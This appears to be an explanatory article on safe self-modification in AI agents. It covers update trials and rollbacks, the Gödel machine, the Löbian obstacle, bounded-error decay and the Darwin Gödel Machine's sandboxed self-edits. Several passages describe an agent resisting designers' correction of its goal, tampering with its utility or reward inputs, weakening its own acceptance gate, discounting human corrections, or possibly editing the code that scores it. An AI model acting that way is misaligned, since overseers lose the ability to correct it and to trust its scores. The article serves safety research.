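# Safe self-modification in AI agents: sandbox tests, update checks and resource limits

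## What a self-update is, and what it means to put safety first

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) carries out a task step by step. The model reads a goal, chooses an action such as searching the web or editing a file, reads the result and chooses again. Most agents keep the configuration their developers gave them, but self-evolving agents change theirs based on what happened in earlier tasks. They rewrite their own instructions, take notes for later, build tools, edit the code that runs them or retrain their model.

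Self-updates are useful because they let an agent adapt without waiting for people to reconfigure it. A customer-service agent constantly meets new products and policies, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) points out that reconfiguring such an agent by hand is slow and costly. But self-updates can also make mistakes last. An ordinary mistake usually ends with the task, while one that gets into the agent's memory or code can recur in every later task.

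A self-update is a lasting change that an agent makes to its own instructions, memory, tools, code or weights. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, require that an update have a persistent effect on how the agent acts. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, do not count appending to a log or shortening a long conversation by a fixed rule as a self-update, but distilling a reusable procedure can count. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reserves the term "self-evolving" for agents that decide when and what to change without human approval at each step, while Wei and colleagues let a person approve the change. The wider usage is more convenient because human approval is one of the safeguards that developers put on updates.

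### The parts an agent can change

An agent has two main parts. One is the model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets. The other is the harness, which makes the model an agent and consists of prompts, tools, memory and the code that runs them. Wei and colleagues list seven jobs for a harness. It runs the loop of actions and controls when it stops, offers tools, assembles the text that the model reads, keeps memory, shortens text that no longer fits in the model's input, hands work to other agents, and enforces permissions while keeping logs. Because the harness enforces permissions, an agent that can freely change its harness could also rewrite its own limits.

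Within these two parts lie five things that a self-update can touch.

- **Instructions.** Claude Code, a programming agent, starts each session by reading a text file with lines such as "Run npm test before committing". Users write the file, but according to Anthropic's documentation the agent can also draft it and suggest improvements.
- **Memory.** Claude Code also keeps notes that the model writes from a user's corrections and preferences. Both the notes and the instruction file are "context, not enforced configuration": they steer the model and cannot block an action.
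- **Tools and skills.** A tool is a function that the model can call, and a skill is a stored procedure. Wei and colleagues describe a public demonstration in which Codex, another programming agent, worked through spreadsheets from a company's regional offices. It wrote itself one tool for batch look-ups and one for summaries, and kept both for later tasks. On the first task its tool calls fell from 13 to 3.
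- **Harness code.** An office agent might gain new code for what happens after a tool fails. One method, HarnessOpt, revised recovery code of this kind along with spreadsheet previews and output checks. In the figures that Wei and colleagues reproduce, the small model GPT-5.4-nano went from 29.89% to 76.51% on a spreadsheet benchmark with its weights untouched. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own source code, belongs here too.
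- **Weights.** An agent can write its own training examples and train its model on them. A shop's assistant might turn a new product manual into questions and answers and learn from those.

People can read a changed instruction or compare two versions of a program line by line, but they may need controlled experiments to find out what a change to a model's weights did.

### The life of an update

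In April 2026, Anthropic published an account of a faulty change to Claude Code's instructions. People, not an agent, proposed the change, but it is a useful example because it went through the same stages as a self-update, and real cases with dates are scarce.

Claude Code was too wordy, so Anthropic proposed an instruction that capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final answers at 100. In a self-evolving agent, the proposal comes from the agent's own records. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) models the proposal stage as a mechanism that turns a record of actions, plus feedback on them, into a set of possible updates. The agent that an update would produce is the candidate, and the agent now in use is the current version.

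The next step is a trial, which developers usually run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where code runs without reaching outside systems. A sandbox limits the damage a bad candidate can do during the trial, but it does not make the trial's tasks more representative. One thing to check for is a regression, where an update makes the agent worse at something it did correctly before. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic tested its new instruction for weeks and found no regressions.

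A person or system then applies the acceptance rule, which determines whether a candidate replaces the current version. If no candidate passes, the current version stays. Chen and colleagues insist that a good trial result is evidence that an update is useful, but not permission to use it everywhere. For example, an agent may correctly find that skipping a confirmation step speeds up work in a test project, but the shortcut may still be inappropriate in a project that handles payments.

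Activation puts the candidate update into use, as when Anthropic shipped its instruction on April 16. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends a canary deployment first, in which operators monitor the candidate while it has only limited exposure.

Monitoring is difficult. Two other faults affected Claude Code in the same period, each for different users and on a different schedule, and Anthropic had trouble telling the complaints apart from normal variation in user feedback. Broader tests eventually showed a 3% drop in quality for two models. Anthropic said the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, which suggests why testing one change at a time can miss such a fault.

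A rollback restores an earlier version of the agent, its records or its working environment. The rollback on April 20 restored the old instructions for later users, but any poor code Claude had written in the preceding four days remained until somebody fixed it.

### The Three Laws

Fang and colleagues proposed in August 2025 that self-evolving agents should obey three laws, modelled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics:

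1. *Endure.* Agents "must maintain safety and stability during any modification".
2. *Excel.* Subject to the first law, they "must preserve or enhance existing task performance".
3. *Evolve.* Subject to the first two, they must be able to improve their own components autonomously as tasks, environments or resources change.

As in Asimov's laws, a lower law never overrides a higher one. No gain in performance, however large, justifies a loss of safety. If an agent can learn a new task only by getting worse at its current ones, it must not learn the new task.

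Fang and colleagues' description of the laws as "practical design constraints" is hard to accept, given the open problems they list. They write that most methods for improving agents put task scores ahead of safety. Most evaluations test an agent at a single moment, although the first law applies to every modification. Legislation such as the EU AI Act and the GDPR, Europe's data protection regulation, assumes static models with fixed decision logic. The survey calls for sandboxes with provable safety, audits that follow an agent as it changes, and licences that adapt with it, but supplies none of these.

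### Can an agent obey the first law?

Read strictly, the law forbids any modification that reduces safety or stability at all. A trial covers a finite number of tasks, but an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language can receive an unlimited variety of them. After any real change, the new version might therefore behave worse on some untried input. Without a proof that covers all inputs, only an agent that never changes is certain to comply, and such an agent does not follow the third law at all.

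An agent's test scores can fall even when the agent hasn't changed. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of simulated trading tasks in which agents revise their memories or skills up to five times, with tests on fresh episodes in between. The score of a comparison agent that kept nothing from one task to the next still fell between two checkpoints in 23.6% of cases, through chance variation alone. A rule that no result may ever get worse would therefore have failed this agent.

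In the same preprint, which nobody has replicated, Lin and colleagues compared an open acceptance rule with a safeguarded one that required an improvement and checked for regressions. The comparison gives some idea of the drawbacks of caution.

| | Open rule | Safeguarded rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Better candidates missed | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| Accepted updates that helped on unseen tasks | 9.3% | 29.5% |
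| Agreement between trial results and unseen tasks | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The last row shows that the safeguarded rule was no better at predicting which updates would work. It halved the harm mainly by adopting far fewer updates, with the share adopted falling by 61 percentage points. Taken to its limit, this approach would reject every update, which is the same as the strict reading.

The alternative is to tolerate some error, but the law would then have to specify a measure, a margin and a probability, and the first law contains none of these. Lonkar proposes a scheme with all three, in which every score runs from 0 to 1. A candidate must beat the current version by at least a stated amount on at least one main objective. On each protected ability, it may fall below a fixed reference version by no more than a stated margin. It must also pass mandatory checks, on tool permissions for instance,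 that no score can offset. The scheme also states the probability that the statistical tests go wrong anywhere in the whole series of candidates. Lonkar, a single independent author, has tried the scheme in a statistical simulation but not on a real agent.

The margin for safety cannot be zero. If an update leaves safety unchanged, its measured effect will still scatter around zero, so it will nearly always fail a test that requires strong evidence of no loss at all. Only updates that clearly improve safety would pass.

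Evidence is also expensive. Wei and colleagues derive a bound for an agent that compares up to K candidates in each of T rounds and draws m fresh, independent tasks per round. With probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's true change in average loss (an error score from 0 to 1) exceeds its measured change by more than

√(2 ln(KT/δ) / m).

With 100 comparisons in all, a 5% chance of error and 500 tasks per round, the term is about 0.17, so a candidate would have to cut the measured loss by more than 17 points before the rule could accept it. For a measured gain of 5 points to suffice, each round would need more than 6,000 fresh tasks. The bound is a worst-case one and sharper methods exist, but the order of magnitude explains why developers are tempted to reuse old test tasks, which breaks the bound's assumption of independence.

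Small tolerances also add up. If each update is allowed to lower the score on an old ability by one point, twenty updates can lower it by twenty, even though every one passes. Lonkar's fixed reference version is meant to prevent this drift, at least until somebody replaces the reference. One good update also doesn't guarantee that another will follow. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) construct two agents with the same starting point, the same tests and the same validated, beneficial first update. One can still improve after that update and the other never does, but nothing measured at the first step distinguishes them.

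### What "stability" can mean

The first law pairs safety with stability, and to comply, a developer must choose among at least six properties. A stability guarantee is a statement that, under given assumptions, an update cannot make a particular property worse, or can do so only with a stated small probability. It covers only that property.

| Sense of "stability" | What one has to compare |
| --- | --- |
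| No loss on tested cases | Both versions' results on each case that the old version got right |
| No fall in average performance | Mean scores of both versions on the same range of tasks |
| Old abilities retained | Scores on an earlier skill before and after the agent learns something else |
| Safe behaviour retained | How often each version causes harm or oversteps its permissions |
| Resource use bounded | Time, money and computation against a ceiling |
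| Recovery possible | The agent and its surroundings after a rollback, against their state before the update |

In practice, an update can do well on one measure and badly on another. Anthropic's instruction caused no loss on the cases in the first tests but lowered quality on a broader set. Averages can also hide losses. Lin and colleagues let agents acquire a skill, gave them three unrelated tasks to learn from, and tested the skill again. With the updating method SkillBoost, the skill improved on average but got worse in 21.3% of the trials. SkillOpt, a rival method, produced losses slightly less often than the agent that never updated, but its losses were larger. In the worst tenth of cases, they averaged 12.7 points on the benchmark's scale, compared with 7.5 for the agent that never updated.

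An agent can also become less safe without becoming less competent. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which experience from harmless tasks made web-browsing and embodied agents less safe. This is an example of misevolution, harmful change that arises from an agent's own updates without an attacker. A test suite made up of ordinary tasks would not detect this loss of safety.

The spreadsheet agent that cut its tool calls from 13 to 3 took 54.9% longer on that first task and used 15.7% more tokens, the units of text that a model processes and its owner pays for. The demonstration's author reports savings from the second task on, but Wei and colleagues found that two sets of the figures do not match. SkillBoost had the best overall gain in the trading benchmark but used about 3.6 times as many tokens as the agent that never updated.

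Recovery is the property people most readily take for granted. Restoring an old file is easy, but an agent may already have built other skills and notes on the bad update, and those remain unless somebody finds and removes them. Chen and colleagues reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing these skills and notes, or on whether the fault stays away once the agent resumes learning. A rollback does even less about effects outside the agent. It changes a robot's next command but doesn't repair a part the robot has already bent, and restoring a clinic's old triage rules doesn't help a patient whose treatment was delayed until it could no longer work.

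## The Gödel machine: changing code only after a proof

A proof could establish that a new version of an agent is at least as good as the old one on every input, which no finite set of trials can do. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for proofs, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself. The design is theoretical, and the paper reports no experiments.

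### How the machine works

The machine starts with a program, p, whose two parts run side by side. One part deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning method, even a mediocre one. The other part searches for proofs. The machine runs in discrete time steps and stops at step T.

Every proof starts from axioms that the designer writes into p:

- **Hardware.** These axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory from one step to the next.
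- **Initial state.** These give the contents of the memory at the start, including p itself. There is no vicious circle, because a program can contain a routine that prints the whole program.
- **Environment.** These state what the designer knows about how the world responds. They may predict it exactly, or only say that it follows one of a given set of probability distributions.
- **Utility.** These define the goal and the cost of computation. Schmidhuber's standard example is the expected sum of all rewards from now until T.

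The axioms also include ordinary arithmetic and probability theory.

The searcher runs short programs called proof techniques, which can change a proof only through a few fixed instructions. One instruction adds an axiom and another applies a rule of inference to two earlier theorems, so a proof can never contain an invalid step. A third reads part of the memory and adds its present contents as a theorem, which is how observations of the world enter the proofs.

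A proof technique also writes a candidate program, *switchprog*, which would carry out the rewrite. The machine then needs a proof of the "target theorem", which concerns a time t slightly in the future:

u(state at t, with the switch on) > u(state at t, with the switch off).

Here u is the utility function. The theorem must refer to a future time t because the machine's state keeps changing while it checks the proof. If enough time remains before t, a short routine turns the switch on, waits until t is over and transfers control to *switchprog*. That program can overwrite everything except the parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

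### Switching now or searching on

The target theorem compares switching to the new program now with leaving the switch off. If the switch stays off, the old program, p, keeps running and might find a better rewrite later. The utility of leaving the switch off therefore includes the value of every rewrite that p could still find.

If its axioms are right, the Gödel machine would reject a rewrite that doubled its speed but erased notes that would soon lead to a tenfold speed-up, because waiting for the larger speed-up is worth more. A rule that accepted every improvement would accept this rewrite.

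Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that, for any formalisable utility function, a rewrite that passes the test has higher utility than waiting for an alternative, provided the axioms are consistent. The proof takes only a few lines because the target theorem already contains this comparison.

The result is "globally optimal" only relative to the utility function, the axioms and the original proof searcher. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, or that the program it ends up with is the best possible one. The axioms can also be consistent but false. If the designer has misdescribed the environment, the machine may correctly prove from the axioms that a rewrite helps, then do worse in the real world after making it.

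A relaxed version of the target theorem replaces ">" with "≥", so the machine may make any change that provably does not lower its utility. This rule is close to the first of the Three Laws, but utility is a single number, so a gain in speed can offset a loss of safety unless the designer chooses a utility function that prevents it.

Schmidhuber argues that later rewrites are kept from doing damage because the machine makes the first rewrite only if it is useful in view of all the later ones it makes possible. The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is better according to the present one, so it cannot switch to a bogus function that promises huge rewards. The proof searcher has no special protection either, and the machine might delete it in a world where the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever.

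### Why useful proofs are hard to find

Some target theorems have short proofs. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8.30. It can prove, without planning the whole route, that it should leave now. Another example is a change that makes a subroutine of the searcher twice as fast. The machine does not have to calculate its lifetime utility to prove that the change is worth the short time it takes to make.

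Improvements to a learning system are rarely so simple. Whether a new learning rule will earn more reward depends on data that nobody has seen yet, so the proof needs axioms about where the data will come from. For a customer-service agent, those axioms would have to describe how customers phrase their complaints and what satisfies them. If the agent contains a neural network, the proof must also account for billions of weights that nobody wrote to a specification. Finally, the proof must show that switching now is better than continuing to search, which requires a bound on what the old program could still have achieved.

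Finding the proof may also take impractically long. The searcher divides its time among proof techniques according to a probability that shrinks with their length. With ten possible instructions, a technique of 20 instructions would have a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so the search could take roughly 10²⁰ times as long as running that technique alone. Schmidhuber proves that this factor does not grow with the difficulty of the proof, which makes the search optimal in the theoretical sense. He expects the machine to shrink the factor by rewriting its searcher, but the original searcher has to find the first such rewrite.

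Gödel's incompleteness theorem also limits the machine. Any consistent system of axioms of this kind leaves some true statements about arithmetic unprovable, so the machine must ignore improvements that are real but unprovable. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. Schmidhuber replies that Rice's theorem concerns infinite domains, while a machine with a limited life deals with a limited number of events. This answers the logical objection well, but a finite problem can still be far too large to solve.

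Schmidhuber answers the objection that the real world is too uncertain for proofs by saying that one can add the axioms of probability, and that the machine-learning literature is full of proofs about random environments. There are many such proofs, but many of them rely on convenient assumptions, such as independent data from a fixed source, and few show that a particular program will do better at a particular job.

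Schmidhuber responds to the difficulty of theorem proving by saying that people face the same limits, and that if nobody can prove that a rewrite is useful, "humans cannot do much either". This seems inconsistent with ordinary engineering, where people routinely adopt unproved improvements because of test results. Schmidhuber's earlier learners also modified themselves without first proving that the changes were useful, and a procedure called the success-story algorithm undid any modification that had not led to faster reward. Two recent methods, PACE and the Statistical Gödel Machine, accept strong statistical evidence in place of proof.

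Proof has one advantage over testing. Testing how a behaviour performs over an agent's whole life would take that whole life, so the agent could test only one behaviour.

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

The assurance about later rewrites holds only if the machine can reason about what its successor will do. This is difficult if the successor also acts on proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, studied the problem in a simpler agent that acts only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action leads to its goal.

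Suppose this agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system T. It cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because it does not know what situations the successor will meet. It needs a general argument:

1. The successor acts only if it has proved in T that the action leads to the goal.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every action of the successor leads to the goal.

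The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code, but it cannot prove step 2. By Löb's theorem (1955), T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" for a statement φ only if T proves φ itself. If T could prove step 2 for every statement, it would therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

The simplest case is the statement 0 = 1. "If T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to the claim that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So the agent has no general way to approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even if an outside observer can see nothing wrong with it. The agent faces the same obstacle when deciding whether to rely on its own future decisions.

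Several remedies partly solve this problem. The agent can use T to prove that a weaker system is sound, and so approve a successor that uses the weaker system. That successor can approve only a still weaker one, and after a fixed number of generations no weaker system is left to use. Alternatively, the agent could check each of the successor's proofs before the successor acts. The agent then doesn't have to prove that the successor's system is sound in general, but the successor can't act without the agent's approval.

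Logicians have also constructed infinite sequences of systems in which each system proves what it needs to about the next. Some of these sequences allow a failure known as the procrastination paradox. An agent that has to press a button once, at any time, leaves the job to its successor because it has proved that the successor will ensure the button gets pressed. Every successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

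Another approach uses probabilities instead of certainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and eventually treats its own future probabilities as reliable. The guarantee holds only in the limit, and the procedure is far too slow to run on real problems.

Some rewrites of a Gödel machine avoid the obstacle, but a new way of reasoning is much harder to approve. If a change speeds up a subroutine and provably leaves its output the same, the machine does not need to establish whether its later theorems will be true, because it would act on the same theorems with or without the change.

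### Judging the future by the present goal

A machine that could prove any provable theorem would still need the right one to prove. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) addresses which theorem that is. It considers agents that can make any change to themselves at any step and know what each change will do, but differ in how they calculate the value of a plan.

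| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Does it foresee how a change will affect its later actions? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Not necessarily | Gives itself a goal that anything satisfies |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | No | Is indifferent to changing itself, and may do damage |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Yes | Makes only changes that cost it nothing by its present goal |

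Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. The hedonistic agent does so and no longer needs to win. The realistic agent declines because its present goal is to win, and its future self would play worse chess.

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its changes and judges them by its current utility function. The Gödel machine's target theorem meets both conditions.

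"Harmless" here means harmless by the agent's original goal. If the designers gave it the wrong goal, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also remove its own habit of exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility. The result also doesn't cover tampering with the goal's inputs. The chess program could still alter the board software to report wins that never happened.

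### Small errors that grow

The realistic agent in that theorem always picks the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) instead studied an agent whose choice at the start is at most ε worse than the best one. The agent can gain at most 1 unit of utility per step and discounts the future, valuing a unit gained one step later at γ units now, where γ is below 1.

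A loss of size δ that begins after n steps counts as only γⁿδ today. An agent that tolerates an error of ε today may therefore adopt a change that causes a loss of ε/γⁿ n steps later. The worst-case loss grows exponentially with n until it reaches the largest loss possible.

With γ = 0.99, the agent can expect at most 100 units from any point onward. If ε is 1 unit, the worst-case loss is about 10 units after 230 steps and all 100 units after about 460.

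Errors in the agent's knowledge, by contrast, cause only a limited loss. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 per step, it loses at most 2 of the 100 units, however long it runs. This is because it never adopts a change that scores worse under its nearly correct utility function.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every slightly imperfect agent will decay. Their analysis assumes unlimited self-modification and no human correction. The effect also depends on discounting, which Schmidhuber's standard utility function does not use. But designers often add a discount to make planning manageable, even when they care just as much about later results.

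### Keeping the ability to learn

A change that raises an agent's utility now can leave it unable to learn later. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) work out when this can happen in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. Their agent, like the Gödel machine, adopts a change only after proving that it raises utility, but it considers only the immediate increase on the evidence it has. The Gödel machine does not have this restriction, so their negative result does not carry over directly to Schmidhuber's design.

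The result concerns a standard kind of learnability, in which a learner given enough examples will very probably find a predictor close to the best in a family of predictors, whatever source the examples come from. Whether a family is learnable in this sense depends on its capacity, or VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that it can label in every possible way. If the capacity is bounded, a known number of examples is enough for every source; otherwise, no number is.

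A self-modifying agent can move from one family to another. Wang and colleagues therefore consider the union of all the families that the agent's own rule could lead it to, and prove that learnability is preserved if and only if this union has bounded capacity. Limiting the capacity of each family separately is not enough, because the union of many small families can have unbounded capacity.

Consider a learner that separates two classes with a polynomial and may raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever doing so increases its utility. A higher degree always fits the existing data at least as well, so every step can look justified. Without a cap on the degree, the curve can become so flexible that a good fit to the existing data no longer indicates how well the learner will classify new cases.

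Wang and colleagues prove that an agent will actually go this far by assuming that it can always find a change that adds capacity without worsening the fit, and that its utility function includes a bonus for capacity. The result depends heavily on the bonus, since an agent rewarded for growing will naturally grow. Without the bonus, an uncapped agent still has no guarantee, but the theorem doesn't show that it will go wrong.

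The proposed safeguard, Two-Gate, accepts a change only if it passes two checks. First, the new predictor must reduce the error on a separate validation set by at least 2ε + τ, where ε allows for sampling error and τ is the required real improvement. Second, the new family of predictors must lie within a larger family of capacity at most K, which the designer fixes before looking at the validation data. With high probability, each accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ.

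Because the larger family is fixed in advance, the agent can reuse the same validation examples for every change, which the bound in the previous section did not allow. The drawback is a large ε, of the order of √((K + ln(1/δ))/n) for capacity K, n examples and a chance of error δ. If the unstated constant is 1, a capacity of 100, 10,000 examples and a 5% chance of error give an ε of about 0.10, so a change would have to cut the measured error by more than 20 percentage points. For a cut of 5 points to be enough, the agent would need about 165,000 examples, even with τ close to zero.

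The guarantee also assumes independent examples from an unchanging source, but an agent's actions influence what it sees next. It is also hard to calculate the capacity of every version of itself an LLM agent might create, and Wang and colleagues list the lack of usable capacity estimates as an open problem. Exceeding the capacity cap forfeits the worst-case guarantee but may do no harm in practice, since large neural networks often generalise well despite enormous capacity.

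Two-Gate works only while it stays in place, and an agent that gains utility by weakening the gate has a reason to do so. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate immutable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to the gate to preserve the cap, but they do not claim to have solved the problem of how to protect the gate.

The same three researchers have since argued that this is a safety issue as well as a statistical one. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), a position paper, describes an agent that learns from task rewards and human corrections, and gradually edits its learning rule to give the corrections less weight. Each correction then changes the agent less than the last, but it still performs well, and tests of its present behaviour may not detect the problem. The claim that agents will do this to increase utility is a hypothesis,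 and the paper supports it with a small synthetic study.

### What people prove in 2026

Current work on formal guarantees has a much more modest goal than proving that a new agent is better. SEVerA, a 2026 framework for self-evolving agents, attaches a formal contract to the output of a model call. If the output breaks the contract, the program uses a fallback that provably satisfies it. For a shop's assistant, the contract might be that a refund never exceeds the price paid, and the fallback might be to refund nothing and refer the customer to a person. The guarantee survives retraining because it depends on the check and the fallback, not the model's weights, but it does not ensure that the refund is the right amount.

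*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proves a property of permissions. Suppose an agent may spend 100 units and produces two improved successors. If both inherit its permissions, together they can spend 200 without either breaking a rule. The paper's protocol keeps a ledger outside the agents. When an agent splits, the ledger shuts off the old version and divides its remaining budget among the new ones in a single step. A rollback counts as a new version, so restoring old code does not restore budget already spent.

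The proof assumes that the operator meets certain conditions, such as ensuring that every protected action passes through the protocol's checkpoints and that the records are authentic. Zhu and Wang state that the proof does not show that new code behaves like old code, so the two successors could still waste all 100 units. In their own tests, the prototype gave the expected answer in all 64 runs of 32 planned decisions, and a separate checker rejected all 28 deliberately corrupted records. The work is a preprint, and the prototype does not yet verify the identity of the program making a request.

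## The Darwin Gödel Machine: testing code changes in a sandbox

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and then takes a programming test to find out whether the change helped. It keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that can change itself but doesn't require a proof that each change is beneficial. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice. For example, they note that a tool for running tests may help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another.

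The "Darwin" in the name refers to how the system breeds a growing population of agents from a single ancestor. *Darwin Gödel Machine* appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference, but its experiments date from 2025 and use the models of that time.

### One round, step by step

The first agent is deliberately simple. It consists of a language model with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing files and overwriting them whole. Every later agent comes out of a round like this one, from the runs on the benchmark SWE-bench:

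1. The system draws a parent at random from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few working children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of a task it failed, its attempted solution and the official tests. It then proposes one general improvement, worded like a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, and the result is the child.
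4. The child attempts 10 tasks, which check that it can still edit code at all. If it can, it gets 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two so far goes on to a set of 200.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

For the draw in step 1, let α be the share of tasks an agent solved and n the number of its children that can still edit code. The agent's weight is

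1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

and its chance of becoming the parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves half its tasks starts with a weight of 0.5, and one that solves a fifth starts with about 0.05. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight is also 0.05, and the system picks either of them about equally often. Only an agent with a perfect score drops out of the draw.

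The main run on SWE-bench lasted 80 rounds, and only 51.3% of the child agents could still edit code, so nearly half of the self-updates broke the agent. Each of these failures could have caused an outage in an agent that people were using, but here it wasted little more than a short test.

The DGM keeps the parent in its archive and adds any working child, even one that scores worse. In the lineage that led to the best SWE-bench agent, two agents, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A rule requiring every child to outscore its parent would have ended that lineage.

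The archive also avoids a difficulty of the original Gödel machine, which had to prove that switching now was better than continuing to search. If the archive keeps every version, trying one doesn't mean giving up the others. But this works only because nobody depends on the DGM's agents during the search. Before an agent can be used, somebody still has to choose a version and activate it in a live system, which is the problem that Exo and MOSS address.

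The agent can edit its own Python code, including its tools, prompts and workflow. It cannot edit the weights of its models, or the program that keeps the archive and selects parents from it. Zhang and colleagues are less clear about whether it can edit the scoring code. Their main text limits changes to the agent's own code, while their ethics statement gives the scope as "the agent's own Python codebase and evaluation harnesses". Read literally, the ethics statement would allow an agent to edit the program that scores its work. The rest of the paper supports the narrower reading, but the limit should be stated unambiguously because it matters for safety.

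### What the 2025 runs achieved

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, which they shorten to SWE-bench, consists of real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot covers several programming languages, and most of its tasks need a solution in a single file.

On SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark figure is the better estimate because the best of many scores on a small test is partly due to luck, a problem that PACE and the Statistical Gödel Machine are designed to control. The SWE-bench figure also comes from a subset of tasks that the DGM used to choose its best agent.

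These gains came from fairly ordinary engineering changes. The DGM changed its editing tool to show selected lines and replace a single piece of text. It also added a step that attempts a task several times and has another model choose the best solution. The winning agents roughly matched the best open-source agent that the SWE-bench team had checked, and on Polyglot they far outscored Aider, a coding agent developed against that benchmark for over a year. They did not match the best closed-source systems.

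To find out which parts of the DGM mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran it with parts removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always branches from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always changes the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

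In one version of the system, the starting agent wrote every change, so nothing the system learned could help it write better ones. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 points on Polyglot, compared with 24. More than half of the improvement therefore doesn't seem to depend on the system getting better at improving agents. The archive looks more important, because without it the agent barely improved on one benchmark and didn't improve at all on the other.

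The compared versions ran for the same number of rounds but at different costs. A run of the full DGM on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000 each. Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gaps in the Polyglot column are probably not just due to chance.

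Testing appears to account for most of the cost. Sixty SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so testing each of the roughly 41 surviving children on 60 tasks would cost about $14,000. Sixty Polyglot tasks cost about $5 with o3-mini, the cheaper model that Zhang and colleagues used for that benchmark.

Testing a winning agent on a benchmark that played no part in its selection is a stronger check on the gains. The SWE-bench winner scored 28.9% on Polyglot, against 14.2% for the starting agent, and the Polyglot winner scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against the starting agent's 20.0%. Zhang and colleagues also swapped the underlying model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the SWE-bench winner solved 59.5% of tasks and the starting agent 19.0%. But when the Polyglot winner was moved from o3-mini to either of these Claude models, it beat the starting agent by little more than one percentage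 point. This looks like evidence that much of the Polyglot gain was specific to o3-mini, though Zhang and colleagues take it as further evidence that the improvements carry over between models.

### What a sandbox restricts

A new child agent can run shell commands, possibly before anyone has read its code. A sandbox confines it with several barriers, and if any one fails, the others can still hold.

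| Layer | What it does | What the DGM had | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process | Runs the code apart from other programs, with no rights over them | Isolated environments for all agents and all self-modification | A flaw in the isolating software lets code out |
| File system | Gives the code its own files and keeps it away from the rest | No ability to modify the host machine | People copy faulty code out of the sandbox and use it |
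| Network | Blocks connections, or allows only chosen ones | Limited access, with a mirror of common software packages | The code misuses a connection that it is allowed to make |
| Time and resources | Stops code that runs too long or uses too much memory or computation | Strict limits on each execution | The code does damage before it reaches the limit |

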